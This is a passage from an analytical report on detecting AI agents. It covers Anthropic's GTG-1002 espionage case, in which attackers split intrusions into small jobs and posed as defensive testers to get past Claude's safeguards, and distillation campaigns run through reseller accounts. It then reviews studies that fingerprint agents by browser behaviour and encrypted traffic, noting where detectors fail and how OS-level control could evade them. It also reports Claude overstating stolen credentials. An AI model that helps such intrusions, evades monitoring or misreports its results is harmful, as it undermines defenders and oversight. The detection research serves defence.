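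Contracts can also be an obstacle, because a provider that has agreed not to retain a customer's prompts has none to match later. Anthropic lists abuse of these agreements as one way researchers tied to hostile states get around its controls.

Reliably linking everyone's requests is a hard technical problem, but privacy is probably the larger obstacle. The autonomy study had only restricted access to the underlying data, and it calls for ways of linking requests that preserve privacy. Anthropic's security staff work under different rules. In one 2026 case, they found that a single account was a reseller's relay serving more than a dozen unrelated customers, and they isolated one customer's run, which had lasted about an hour. If they can separate sessions inside one account, the information needed to link requests is often there. The main limit seems to be how far Anthropic is willing to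 trace customers it does not suspect of anything.

### GTG-1002

In 2025 Anthropic published a post and a longer report, both titled *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, about an operation it had detected in mid-September. Anthropic attributed the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code against about thirty organisations and broke into a handful of them.

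The attackers' software divided each intrusion into small technical jobs, assigned them to several instances of Claude and tracked progress itself. Each job looked legitimate on its own, and the attackers told Claude that it was doing defensive testing. Someone rating single tool calls, as in the autonomy study, could easily have found nothing wrong with any of them. According to Anthropic's full report, the sustained nature of the activity eventually triggered detection.

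Anthropic concluded from the tempo, volume and patterns of requests that Claude had done 80 to 90% of the tactical work on its own. At the peak, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second. The post originally gave the rate as "thousands of requests per second"; Anthropic corrected this the next day, but readers had no logs to check either version against.

Even the corrected rate is strong evidence of automation. Because the instances ran in parallel, they could together send several requests per second without any one of them being fast. For example, twenty instances that each send a request every five seconds produce four per second, but no person could read and approve the steps of twenty sessions at that pace.

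Anthropic's other argument is weaker. Claude took in far more data than it wrote, which Anthropic treats as confirmation that Claude was analysing stolen files rather than writing explanations for a person to read. But a model that receives the whole history with each request takes in far more than it writes even if a person approves every step.

The group's members still made the main decisions, at perhaps four to six points per campaign. They approved the move from scouting a network to attacking it, the use of stolen credentials, and the final choice of which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting a database and a person spent five to twenty minutes reviewing the results. The operation was therefore unattended for hours at a time.

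These times don't match Anthropic's estimate that humans contributed 10 to 20% of the effort. If the short times are paired with each other and the long times with each other, the human share is 3 to 5% of the total time. Both figures could be right if effort includes choosing targets and setting up campaigns, but Anthropic doesn't define the unit. It also doesn't explain how it timed the reviews. A provider can see a report go out and a new instruction come back, but the reviewer may have spent part of the interval on something else.

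Claude's transcripts were not fully reliable evidence of the intrusions either. Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work, or presented public information as a discovery, so Anthropic had to verify which break-ins had succeeded.

Outsiders could check very little of this. Anthropic named no victims and did not explain why it held the Chinese state responsible. Critics also faulted the report for omitting network addresses, domain names, file hashes and sample commands, which defenders use to search their own systems for the same intruder. Anthropic notified affected organisations and shared information with authorities and industry partners, so some of them may have been able to check its account against their own logs.

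In its September 2026 misuse report, Anthropic claims that every class of attacker it investigated now works this way: people set the targets and review what the agents steal. In one case, attackers who had breached a software company took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, spanning over 40 corporate customers, in about 34 hours. Anthropic says AI agents did nearly all of the work but gives no percentage this time.

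### Rival laboratories behind thousands of accounts

GTG-1002 stood out partly because of its speed. Other large operations spread their requests across so many accounts that a single account may look ordinary. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude, an average of fewer than 700 per account. It alleges that they did this for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Anthropic attributes over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

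Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the developers went through resellers that run large pools of accounts and replace any accounts that Anthropic bans. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of unrelated customers.

The signs of automation appeared only across accounts. Hundreds of accounts sent tens of thousands of variations on one prompt, all aimed at the same narrow skill. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent identical traffic patterns at coordinated times. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, nearly half of MiniMax's traffic moved to it within 24 hours.

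Anthropic used network addresses, request metadata, technical infrastructure and, in some cases, sightings by other companies to identify who was behind the accounts. Metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff and led to particular researchers at DeepSeek. The timing of MiniMax's requests matched its published product plans. Only Anthropic can compare these profiles and plans with the requests. It did not say which metadata matched, which matters because an impostor could copy a name or an email address far more easily than they could fake months of traffic from a company's own network.

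In its September 2026 report, Anthropic accused seven Chinese developers and gave counts for five of them.

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 at the peak |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380, in one ten-day operation |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | No figure |
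| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273, over ten days |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 |

At its peak, the Alibaba campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or roughly 860 per account. A single developer with a busy coding agent could also make 860 a day, so a per-account volume limit would either miss the campaign or catch many legitimate customers.

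Anthropic's figures for Alibaba changed over the summer. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* reports that Anthropic, in a letter of 10 June, told two US senators of 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That total is compatible with the later one, because even if all 28.8 million fell in May and early June, the remaining 122 million would average about 2.2 million a day until the end of July, below the stated peak. The account numbers are harder to compare, because in September Anthropic described a first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts and a second of unstated size, some of which also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. It did not explain how it divided the traffic of shared accounts between the companies.

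Two of the September cases show how little a request's text may reveal about whether anyone is present. According to Anthropic, Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days and presented Claude's answers as those of its own Kimi model. Anthropic saw requests from fraudulent accounts run by software, but many of the customers were presumably waiting for the answers. Xiaomi instead saved its customers' conversations and later replayed them through Claude to produce training data. Nobody was waiting for those replies, but the requests also contained questions that people had typed, so a classifier that looks for human messages could detect a person in both cases.

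It is also harder to say who the operator is in these cases, because Moonshot ran the relay but its customers chose the tasks. One customer was an engineer building an internal system for a Chinese state-owned company, whose code and live credentials ended up with Anthropic without the engineer's knowledge.

Anthropic also learned something about its rivals' research. It reports that Alibaba used Claude to help build training environments for its models and to study new model designs, and that Zhipu used Claude to write training tasks and grade other models' answers. If developers promised to limit how much of their research they leave to agents, a provider could find some evidence of whether a competitor that used its models was keeping that promise, but it would not see the work that the competitor gave to its own models.

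Anthropic has an interest in how others receive these claims. In the June letter, it asked Congress to penalise the laboratories responsible and further restrict Chinese access to advanced chips. Its spokesperson declined to give CNBC details. Alibaba did not respond to requests for comment, according to a Reuters report carried in Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

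*Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. Tian argued that distillation is common across the industry and that Anthropic wants to hold back Chinese competitors. Anthropic agrees that distillation is a legitimate method in itself, and neither of Tian's points settles whether the accounts belonged to Alibaba. SenseTime was later among the seven companies that Anthropic accused.

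The National (2026) quotes a user of the social network X who complains that nobody outside Anthropic can verify what the company says. This is largely true of the distillation cases, though less so of some others in the September report. For a network of fake dating apps, Anthropic published web domains, a network address and the names of the app packages, which security teams can look for in their own records, but it published no such details for the seven laboratories.

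## Experiments that tell agents from people at the websites they visit

Website owners don't receive an agent's prompts, but if the agent operates a real browser, a script in the page can record pointer movements, key presses and scrolling, which a provider's API logs lack. An agent that only downloads the page, as in the invoicing example, never runs the script, so the owner sees only its request. In three studies from 2026, researchers used browser records to tell agents from people. They ran the agents themselves, so unlike the researchers who studied Moltbook, they knew which sessions came from software.

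### How the researchers collected their sessions

For *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a website with three tasks: booking a flight, shopping and replying in a forum. They tested OpenAI's Atlas and ChatGPT Agent, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, Perplexity's Comet, Meta's Manus, and two open-source programs, Browser Use and Skyvern. Each of the seven agents made 1,000 runs. The researchers also recorded 546 sessions from 56 undergraduates, who did the same tasks on their own computers.

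The researchers collected two kinds of fingerprint. A fingerprint is a set of features that can identify a visitor as a certain kind of software. A browser fingerprint consists of details the browser reveals about itself and the computer it runs on, such as screen size, fonts and time zone. A behavioural fingerprint describes how the visitor types, scrolls and moves the mouse.

Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, also recorded behaviour, and added three kinds of network evidence: the timing of requests, their headers, and the message a browser sends to set up an encrypted connection, which lists the encryption options it supports. They ran AutoGen, Browser Use, Skyvern, Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's Operator through seven pages 30 times each. Some pages contained traps, such as a button that appears only when the pointer passes over its panel. Thirty people visited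 the same pages, and three conventional web crawlers made 30 visits each.

*What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that sorts website visitors into people, conventional bots and AI agents. For the agents, the team recorded 1,025 sessions in which Claude operated Chrome through Playwright, a tool that lets software control a browser. The ten tasks included filling in a form, logging in and following links on Wikipedia. For human behaviour, they used a public collection of more than 14,000 mouse recordings of people solving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep bots out. They simulated 5,000 sessions by conventional bots because real bot traffic with reliable labels is hard to get. Two of the six authors work at a company, Kontext.

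### What a score of 0.991 means

All three studies report F1 scores. For agents, precision *P* is the share of sessions labelled "agent" that came from agents, and recall *R* is the share of agent sessions that the detector labelled correctly. F1 combines them as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), so it is high only if both are high. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for all the classes.

Recall alone isn't enough to judge a detector. One that Choudhary and colleagues built used a single feature, the straightness of the cursor's path, and labelled every visitor an agent, so its recall for agents was 1. A third of the test sessions came from agents, so its precision was 1/3 and its F1 for agents was 0.5. It never labelled anyone a person or a bot, so its F1 for both was zero and its macro-F1 was 0.17.

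With five well-chosen features, macro-F1 rose to 0.991. The researchers also trained three kinds of classifier on ten random splits of the data using the full set of features, and none of the 30 resulting classifiers misclassified an agent. The remaining errors were confusions between people and simulated bots, so the 0.991 depends partly on how the researchers simulated the bots.

The table gives the scores by type of evidence. The columns are not directly comparable because each detector had a different set of visitors to tell apart. For Kang and colleagues, the connection set-up and header scores are averages over the six agents and people only. The published averages, 0.725 and 0.799, also include the three crawlers, which were easy to recognise.

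| Evidence | Wang and colleagues | Kang and colleagues | Choudhary and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser fingerprint | 0.82 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Connection set-up | Not tested | 0.61 | Not tested |
| Request headers | Not tested | 0.71 | Not tested |
| Request timing | Not tested | 1.00 | Not tested |
| Typing, scrolling and mouse | 0.999 | 0.88 | 0.991 with five features |
| Everything collected | 1.000 | 0.97 | 0.990 to 0.996 |

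Behaviour was a better signal than the browser fingerprint, the headers or the connection set-up wherever the researchers compared them. Timing is an exception, with a perfect score, but there is good reason to doubt that score. Kang and colleagues calculated one timing feature, the variability of an agent's request rate, by pooling all of that agent's runs. If they then gave each run its agent's pooled value, the feature would have revealed the correct label, which would explain why timing alone scored higher than all the evidence combined. When they tested the classifier on requests as they arrived, timing scored close to zero, which they attribute to having too few requests for a stable estimate.

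The samples are also too small to show that false alarms are rare. Wang and colleagues tested their detector on a fifth of their sessions, including about 109 from people. Even if it classified all of those correctly, its true false-alarm rate for people could be as high as 3%. With only 30 people, as in the study by Kang and colleagues, a detector that made no errors could still have a true rate as high as about 12%. In the earlier example of a provider with a million accounts, a false-alarm rate of 2% made two thirds of the flags wrong.

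### The software between the model and the page

A person moving a mouse produces many closely spaced pointer positions, but the agents that Wang and colleagues tested produced none between clicks. The pointer appeared at the target in a single movement event, and the button press and release followed immediately.

How the agents entered text was just as distinctive. ChatGPT Agent, Atlas and Comet pasted it into fields. Manus, Browser Use and Skyvern pressed keys, with average gaps between keys of 1.4, 5.3 and 9.5 milliseconds respectively. Claude for Chrome usually changed a field's contents without pressing any keys. People typed much more slowly and irregularly, and often pressed the next key before releasing the last one. ChatGPT Agent could sometimes be identified because it reported running on a Mac but pasted with the Windows shortcut.

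Scrolling distinguished people from agents less clearly. Most agents scrolled in shorter, more uniform bursts than people, but ChatGPT Agent scrolled further and for longer than the students did.

Choudhary and colleagues expected agents to be recognisable by a pause while the model reasons, followed by a burst of actions. They designed four features to measure this pattern, but removing all four did not make the detector miss any agents. The frequency of mouse movement events and the variation in click length were enough to catch every agent with no false alarms. They conclude that the detector recognises the automation software, not the agent's reasoning. By their description, every version of the detector in this feature search also had seven yes-or-no facts about the browser, such as whether it declared itself automated, so the detector may have needed more than those two features.

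The researchers also tried to disguise the agents. They added curved mouse paths and random delays, then paths from a model trained on human movements, and finally recordings of real people's movements. The detector caught all 1,274 disguised sessions. According to the researchers, the recorded paths failed because Playwright still issued the click itself, without the mouse movement that normally precedes it. Their explanation is incomplete, though. They attribute the detector's success partly to clicks of nearly constant length, but in most of the disguised sessions they had varied click length to match people's.

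Comparing the studies strengthens the argument that these detectors recognise software rather than models. Claude appears in all three, each time with different software between it and the page. When Wang and colleagues used the Chrome extension, Claude normally filled fields without any key presses. When Kang and colleagues used Anthropic's computer-use model, it produced many key presses. A website owner who had learned to recognise one would not necessarily recognise the other.

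The request timings also fit this argument. Kang and colleagues ran AutoGen, Browser Use and Skyvern with the same model, GPT-5-mini. AutoGen and Skyvern had similar request rates, with long intervals between requests, while Browser Use's rate was closer to Operator's. Claude and Gemini had the shortest intervals. How an agent reads a page did not determine its pace. AutoGen reads a structured list of the page's controls and Skyvern mainly uses screenshots, yet they were about equally slow. Claude is widely believed to use screenshots too, but it was much faster than Skyvern. The researchers conclude that timing depends more on the design of the whole system than on the type of agent. This is plausible, but they had only six systems, and Claude and Skyvern also ran on different models.

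They describe the pace of AutoGen and Skyvern as human-like, although both were running with nobody approving their steps.

These fingerprints identify a program more readily than its operator. Anyone can download Browser Use, so recognising it doesn't reveal who started it. Fingerprints may not even show who developed the model. Claude and Gemini had almost identical headers and connection set-ups, which Kang and colleagues take as a sign that they share a back-end system. But with tools of this kind, the customer's software carries out the clicks, so the researchers may simply have run both models through the same browser set-up. Some agents sign their requests to identify themselves, but this is voluntary.

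### Agents that use the computer's own mouse and keyboard

Software can control a browser without a tool like Playwright by reading the screen and sending mouse and keyboard input through the operating system, which passes it to the browser much as it would input from a real device. Choudhary and colleagues excluded this method from their experiment, along with devices that imitate a physical mouse and some browser extensions that act on the page directly. They expect that agents using any of these methods would probably evade their detector.

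This limits the result considerably, because an operator who wants to avoid detection can choose how to control the browser. The disguised agents in the experiment changed their movements and delays but still used Playwright. Choudhary and colleagues expect their findings to carry over to other tools that control Chrome through the same interface, but they have not tested this either.

### New tasks, new versions and unfamiliar agents

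To see how well their detector works on a new task, Wang and colleagues trained it on two of their three tasks and tested it on the third. With behaviour alone as input, F1 fell from 0.999 to 0.80 on the forum task, 0.74 on shopping and 0.63 on flight booking. Mistaking Comet for Manus lowers these scores, as does mistaking a person for an agent, so they don't show how many people the detector would have wrongly flagged.

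Adding the browser fingerprint brought the scores back up to between 0.93 and 0.97. But the agents ran in the same environments in training and testing, so the detector could partly recognise the computers rather than the agents. When Atlas, Browser Use and Claude for Chrome ran on the same Mac, they had the same browser fingerprint. On a customer's own computer, these agents might well share a fingerprint with the customer.

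Neither Wang and colleagues nor Kang and colleagues trained a detector on one version of an agent and tested it on the next, but two findings suggest that it would perform worse. ChatGPT Agent's browser fingerprint changed during the measurements, probably because OpenAI changed how the agent worked. The two studies also disagree about Skyvern. Wang and colleagues tested version 0.2.23 and saw its pointer jump straight to each target, as every other agent's did. Kang and colleagues recorded far more mouse movement from Skyvern than from the other agents and called its behaviour human-like. The versions or set-ups may have differed. A rule that agents don't move the mouse would catch Skyvern in the first study but miss it in the second.

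A prompt can change an agent's fingerprint even without an update. For the forum task, Wang and colleagues used one sentence in the prompt to tell the agents to type their replies instead of pasting them. Claude for Chrome switched to pressing keys, which changed one of the features that best distinguish agents. It was still easy to tell from a person because its key presses were less than a millisecond apart.

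Agents that a detector has never encountered are harder to identify. The classifiers must assign every visitor to a class they learned in training, so they will label an unfamiliar agent as a familiar one or as a person. Choudhary and colleagues came closest to testing this. They trained four classifiers on only people and simulated bots, then gave them the 1,025 agent sessions. The classifiers labelled 39.1%, 34.5%, 30.0% and 0% of these sessions as human. The researchers say that these figures don't depend on how they simulated the bots. This is doubtful, because each classifier learned to separate people from bots using those simulations, and different ones could have produced quite different figures.

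The detectors also need time to work. Wang and colleagues found that the combined fingerprints nearly reached their full accuracy after about a minute of activity, while behaviour alone took about three minutes. Kang and colleagues report an F1 just above 0.6 after three requests. A website that sees an agent for only one page would have much less data to work with.

Wang and colleagues also compared their detector with the free bot controls from Cloudflare, a network company that sells more advanced bot detection. Cloudflare's controls fully blocked only Manus, and the other six agents completed their tasks. Manus is on Cloudflare's list of verified bots, so it was probably blocked because it identifies itself. A website owner therefore can't rely on the free controls to stop agents. The comparison is weaker evidence about which detection method is better, because the researchers had trained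 their detector on the same seven agents and the same website.

### How realistic were the human sessions?

A detector trained on unusual human sessions may learn the circumstances of the experiment instead of the difference between people and software. The clearest example is the CAPTCHA recordings, because solving a visual puzzle takes a lot of mouse movement and no typing or scrolling, while the agents typed, scrolled and read articles. Choudhary and colleagues checked for this by removing the features tied to typing and scrolling, and the detector still caught every agent. But they kept the rate of mouse movements, which also depends on the task. Someone filling in a form mostly with the keyboard may hardly touch the mouse. The researchers recommend repeating the test with people doing the same tasks as the agents.

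Kang and colleagues gave people and agents the same pages, but had the people use a laptop belonging to the researchers to protect their privacy. The headers identified people with an F1 of 0.95, but some of that success may have come from recognising the laptop. The researchers also told participants to visit each page only once and to close the browser at the end, and monitored whether they complied.

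The students in the study by Wang and colleagues used their own computers, which is closer to normal browsing. But they were all undergraduates at one university and received extra credit for taking part. Each was supposed to repeat every task three times, so unless the researchers split the training and test data by person, they tested the detector mostly on students whose other sessions were in its training data.

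Some people also browse in ways that resemble the agents. A password manager fills in fields without key presses, a screen-reader user may never move the pointer, and someone on a phone has no mouse. A website that blocked visitors based on these features would need to know how often it turned away such people, and none of the three samples was designed to measure that.

### The same agent, with and without a supervisor

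All three studies tested whether software was operating the browser, not whether a person was watching the software. Kang and colleagues ruled out supervision by instructing every agent in the prompt, "Never ask for confirmation."

To find out whether supervision leaves a trace, researchers would have to run the same version of an agent on the same computer, website and tasks, and randomly assign each run to one of four conditions:

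- Nobody is present, and the agent has permission for every step in advance.
- A person reads and approves each step before the agent takes it.
- A person watches and can stop the agent, but approves nothing.
- Software approves each step after a delay copied from the recorded delays of real approvers.

None of the three studies ran this experiment. The last condition matters because approval takes time. If a detector could distinguish approved runs from unattended ones but not from runs with copied delays, it would only be detecting the delay. Any operator could then imitate supervision by adding pauses.

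Most of the features in the three studies would probably be useless for telling unattended agents from agents whose actions a person approves. Whether or not a person approved a click, the software sends the same headers and makes the pointer jump in the same way. The main difference would be in the intervals between actions.

Suppose an unattended agent leaves an average of 8 seconds between actions, with a standard deviation of 6, and approval adds an average of 3 seconds, with a standard deviation of 3. Supervised intervals then average 11 seconds, with a standard deviation of √(6² + 3²) ≈ 6.7. An observer could call a session supervised if its average interval exceeds 9.5 seconds. If the intervals are independent, this rule would be wrong in about 11 to 13% of sessions with 25 intervals, but in only about 1% of sessions with 100.

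But the observer would have to know that this agent takes 8 seconds on this task when nobody is present. A slower agent that averages 11 seconds unattended would look supervised, and Kang and colleagues found that agents differ widely in pace. A website owner usually doesn't know which version of an agent is visiting, which model it runs on or what task it has. The experiment should therefore test the detector on agents, tasks and supervisors that were not in its training data.

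Someone who is only watching an agent might still take over the mouse, perhaps to correct a mistake or enter a password, and the page could then record natural hand movement between the agent's cursor jumps. The experiment could measure how often supervisors do this, and so how many attended sessions a website would fail to recognize if it relied on these interventions.

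## Experiments on encrypted traffic between agents and models

Someone on the network path sees encrypted packets, the small units in which networks carry data, but cannot read prompts or record pointer movements. Researchers have used the size, direction and timing of packets to identify models and agents and to infer what people were asking about. None of the experiments below tested whether packets reveal that an agent is unattended.

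### What encryption leaves visible

Web services encrypt their traffic with a protocol called TLS, which hides the content but not the metadata. Each packet's address stays visible because the network needs it to deliver the packet. A message's approximate length is also visible because encryption adds a fairly constant amount to it.

An observer can learn more from encrypted traffic when a model streams its reply. The model writes one token at a time, and most services send each token as soon as it is ready so that the user doesn't have to wait. Suppose a reply begins with tokens of 3, 6, 3 and 7 characters, and formatting and encryption add 100 bytes to each. The observer sees packets of 103, 106, 103 and 107 bytes and can subtract 100 from each to get the token lengths. The gaps between packets also show how fast the text is arriving.

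In 2024, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and Mirsky used token lengths to recover text from encrypted replies. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) reports that the attack reconstructed 27% of AI assistants' replies and inferred the topic of 53%. Whisper Leak, an attack that McDonald and Bar Or published in 2025, infers the topic of a prompt from packet sizes and timing. It worked across 28 models.

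*Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that major providers had begun to defend against such attacks before Whisper Leak appeared. The providers sent several tokens together and padded each packet to a multiple of a fixed size. If that size is 32 bytes, all four packets in the example become 128 bytes long. Zhang and colleagues consider these defences largely effective against methods that reconstruct replies, but an observer can still see when a reply starts, how long it lasts and roughly how much data it contains.

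### Recognising an agent

Zhang and colleagues used this remaining information to build AgentPrint, a classifier that identifies which agent a person is using. They tested it on 50 popular GPTs, which are customised versions of ChatGPT that can search the web, run code or call outside services. A scripted browser submitted prompts to the GPTs, and the researchers kept 7,311 recordings of the resulting traffic. They divided each recording into 1,800 time slices, counted the packets and bytes sent in each direction during each slice, and trained a neural network on the counts.

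The recordings differ because the agents use different tools. An agent that makes images typically sends a short description, pauses, and then sends a large burst of data. A web search produces one burst during retrieval and another while the agent writes the summary. The tools ran on OpenAI's servers, so the recordings contain the pauses caused by tool calls but not the calls themselves. The invoicing agent would produce quite different traffic, because its software ran on the developer's machine and sent every tool result back over the network.

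AgentPrint reached an F1 of 0.866 using all the connections the browser opened, and 0.824 using only the connection to ChatGPT. When the researchers added 428 recordings from 166 GPTs that the classifier was not meant to identify, the scores fell slightly, to 0.848 and 0.812. Only about one recording in eighteen came from these other GPTs. Users had created more than 750,000 GPTs by October 2024, so the share of traffic from other GPTs could be much higher on a real network, and false alarms would then make up more of the results.

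Some of the researchers' choices also made the agents easier to recognise. They excluded GPTs that used no special tools, wrote prompts that would trigger each agent's main function, and discarded short text-only replies. AgentPrint most often confused agents that mainly produced text. The researchers split the recordings at random into training and test sets, so an agent's test prompts probably resembled its training prompts.

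Like a browser fingerprint, AgentPrint can often identify a product but not its operator. It also provides no evidence about whether a person is supervising the agent. A script typed every prompt, so the researchers had no recordings of people for comparison, and most conversations were a single prompt and reply.

### Recognising a model

The model also leaves a pattern in the traffic. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, sent 60 prompts to each of ten freely downloadable models 100 times, for 60,000 exchanges in total. They calculated 176 statistics from the packets, dropped eight that never varied, and trained a classifier to identify the model from the rest, without using network addresses. They tested it only on prompts not in its training data.

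The abstract gives a balanced accuracy of 97.7%, while the detailed results give 95.7%. Balanced accuracy is the share of exchanges the classifier labelled correctly, calculated for each model and then averaged, so guessing among ten models would score 10%. With twenty models, accuracy was 92.2%. The classifier could also distinguish two models built on the same base model.

The most useful statistics described bursts, which are runs of packets in one direction. The researchers estimated that the sizes of the bursts in a reply provide 3.02 of the 3.32 bits (log₂ 10) needed to identify one of ten equally likely models.

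Much of this information may come from a formatting detail. The size of the smallest burst barely varied within a model and took eight values across the ten models. If it never varied within a model, it alone would supply between 2.85 and 2.92 bits. Pouryousef and colleagues suggest that the size could reflect how the server ends a reply or what extra data it attaches. Some services repeat the model's name in every streamed message, so the classifier may partly have measured the length of the name, which an operator could easily change.

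The test conditions were favourable too. All ten models were small. The researchers ran them on their own server and recorded the traffic before long-distance travel over the internet could disturb its timing. The server sent each piece of text separately, without the batching that commercial providers use. The classifier also only had to choose among models it had been trained on. Outsiders can't normally collect sample traffic from a developer's unreleased model, so they couldn't train a classifier to recognise it.

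Even small changes in how a model was used made identification harder. In a separate test, adding instructions before and after each prompt reduced accuracy from 93.2% to 69.5%. Changing the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's wording is, reduced it to between 75% and 89%. Operators change prompts and settings for ordinary reasons, so a classifier could lose accuracy even if nobody is trying to evade it.

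Pouryousef and colleagues also tried to infer what the model was being used for. The classifier, using only the reply's packets, correctly identified 67.4% of the time which of six kinds of prompt a person had sent, compared with 16.7% for guessing. It most often confused programming with mathematics, because answers to both tend to have a similar structure.

Their experiment with teams of agents is the most similar to the agent loops described earlier. Teams of two to five agents, all running the same small model, worked on ten kinds of task, such as repairing software, analysing contracts and answering medical questions. The classifier identified the kind of task about 85% of the time from the whole team's traffic, though the abstract reports a best result of 90.7%. Its accuracy from one agent's traffic was 66.5% or 78%, depending on how the team was organised.

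But the classifier's accuracy depended heavily on how the agents were organised. In some teams a central planner coordinated the work, while in others the agents talked directly to each other. When the researchers trained the classifier on one arrangement and tested it on the other, accuracy dropped from 83% to 52%. An outsider who doesn't know how an operator has arranged its agents would face the same problem.

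The tasks also came from several test collections, and the amount of data that agents sent was among the most informative features. The classifier may therefore have relied partly on the typical prompt length in each collection. Without size information, it still identified 54% to 59% of the tasks, so the timing of the traffic does reveal something about an agent's task.

### Looking on the computer instead

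Canale and Soulis wanted to help employers find agents that staff run without approval, and they list several drawbacks of using encrypted traffic to do this. The employer needs a place on the network path where it can record packets, and a trained classifier for each agent and provider. It gets only a probability, with no link to a particular program or user. It can't see laptops away from the company network, or models that run entirely on a laptop. If an agent uses a reseller of many companies' models, the traffic shows only the reseller's address.

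They therefore built Agent Detector, an open-source program that runs on Windows computers and scans them every hour. It checks which programs are connected to known AI services and whether those programs have started a command shell, which lets them run commands on the computer. It also looks for installed AI tools, their settings and traces of recent use. Its catalogue covers 39 tools and has 184 entries for AI service addresses.

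Canale and Soulis use the term "behavioural twin" for an ordinary script that connects in the same way and runs the same commands as an agent, but contacts a service unrelated to AI. A detector that relies only on behaviour must either flag both programs or miss both. To distinguish them, it must also identify the service each one contacts.

The experiment used twelve artificial agents and nine harmless programs, three of which were twins. Two simple rules based on connections and command shells caught nine and ten of the agents, but both also flagged all three twins and a routine software installation. Agent Detector flagged none of the harmless programs. Over five runs, it found ten of the agents at least four times and the other two three times.

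The test included only nine harmless programs, so the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 34%. Canale and Soulis had also corrected their detector after seeing its mistakes in earlier runs of the same test, so some of the results are not independent, as they acknowledge. They scanned each artificial agent within seconds of starting it, which is much more favourable to detection than scanning hourly.

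Agent Detector often identifies a provider from the computer's record of recent address lookups, which expires within minutes. If an agent keeps one connection open for an hour, the detector may recognise the provider only at the beginning. Anthropic avoids this problem by publishing a range of addresses reserved for its API. Even so, an agent that contacted Anthropic's API intermittently appeared in only 15 of 40 scans. The detector entirely missed an agent that used an unlisted relay, one that ran for five seconds and one inside a virtual machine.

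The argument about twins also applies to supervision, because a run that someone silently watches can match an unwatched run in both its behaviour and the service it contacts.

Agent Detector could still provide some evidence of whether anyone is at the computer. When it finds an unapproved agent, it shows the user a notice to acknowledge and repeats it at every scan that still detects the agent. A notice that stays unanswered for hours would suggest that nobody is there. An acknowledgement is less informative, because any program running under the user's account could write the same record. But an outside party would need the computer owner's cooperation to install the detector.

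### Why it is harder to judge what an agent is doing

Agent Detector can show that a program is probably an agent, but a regulator or someone responding to an intrusion may also need to know whether its actions are harmful. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) tested how much content a detector needs to determine this. The main data set had 605 normal sessions and 3,797 in which an attacker had altered a tool's input, its output, or both.

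Zavrak measured performance with AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen attacked session a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one, so guessing scores 0.5. A detector that used only metadata scored 0.64. With access to the text of the tool calls and results, the best neural network scored 0.917 and a simpler method based on decision trees scored 0.975.

The metadata detector did poorly because the attacks changed what the agents read and wrote but often left the sequence of tools unchanged. An agent that opens the wrong file uses the same tool as one that opens the right file, and the two results may be about the same length.

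Zavrak also shows that a careless test can hide this weakness. When the same tasks appeared in the training and test data, the detector scored 0.90 using metadata, because it could learn which tools went with which task. It scored only 0.64 on new tasks.

Zavrak's result suggests that an observer could correctly identify an agent and still miss an attack. It doesn't prove that packet analysis would fail, because the metadata included tool names, which encryption would hide from the observer, and left out timing that the observer could record.

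Detection is imperfect even with access to content. On a second data set, with subtler attacks and shorter sessions, the best detector scored only 0.784. In the main data set, the attacked sessions all used one model while the normal ones used eight, so the detector may have partly been detecting that model's style.

Identifying a model or agent is easier than detecting a harmful action, because its software and speed affect much of the traffic in a session, whereas a harmful action may depend on a single word. Researchers can also collect examples of a known agent's traffic by running it as often as they like, but they have no comparable way to collect examples of every harmful thing an agent might do.

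### Who could record the traffic, and whose privacy is at stake

An employer perhaps has the simplest case for recording traffic, because it runs the network and often owns the computers. Canale and Soulis note that an organisation subject to the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, must know which outside companies process personal data for it. This gives the employer a reason to look for unapproved agents, but data protection law limits how it can monitor its staff.

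An internet provider can see far more people's traffic, but it has a weaker reason to inspect it, and many countries' laws protect the confidentiality of communications. A cloud host can observe the machines it rents out, so it is well placed to watch an agent running on one. Its contracts and local law determine what it may record. A state may be able to compel either company to collect data, usually under legal conditions. A rival developer normally has no right to record traffic on someone else's network.

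None of these parties would necessarily see internal deployment, so proposals to find agents by watching traffic to model providers could miss it.

The privacy objection applies to all of these observers. To find agents on a network, they would first have to record and classify traffic from people using chatbots for ordinary purposes. Weiss and colleagues and Whisper Leak showed that the same recordings could reveal what those people are asking about. An employer looking for unapproved software could learn that an employee is asking about an illness.

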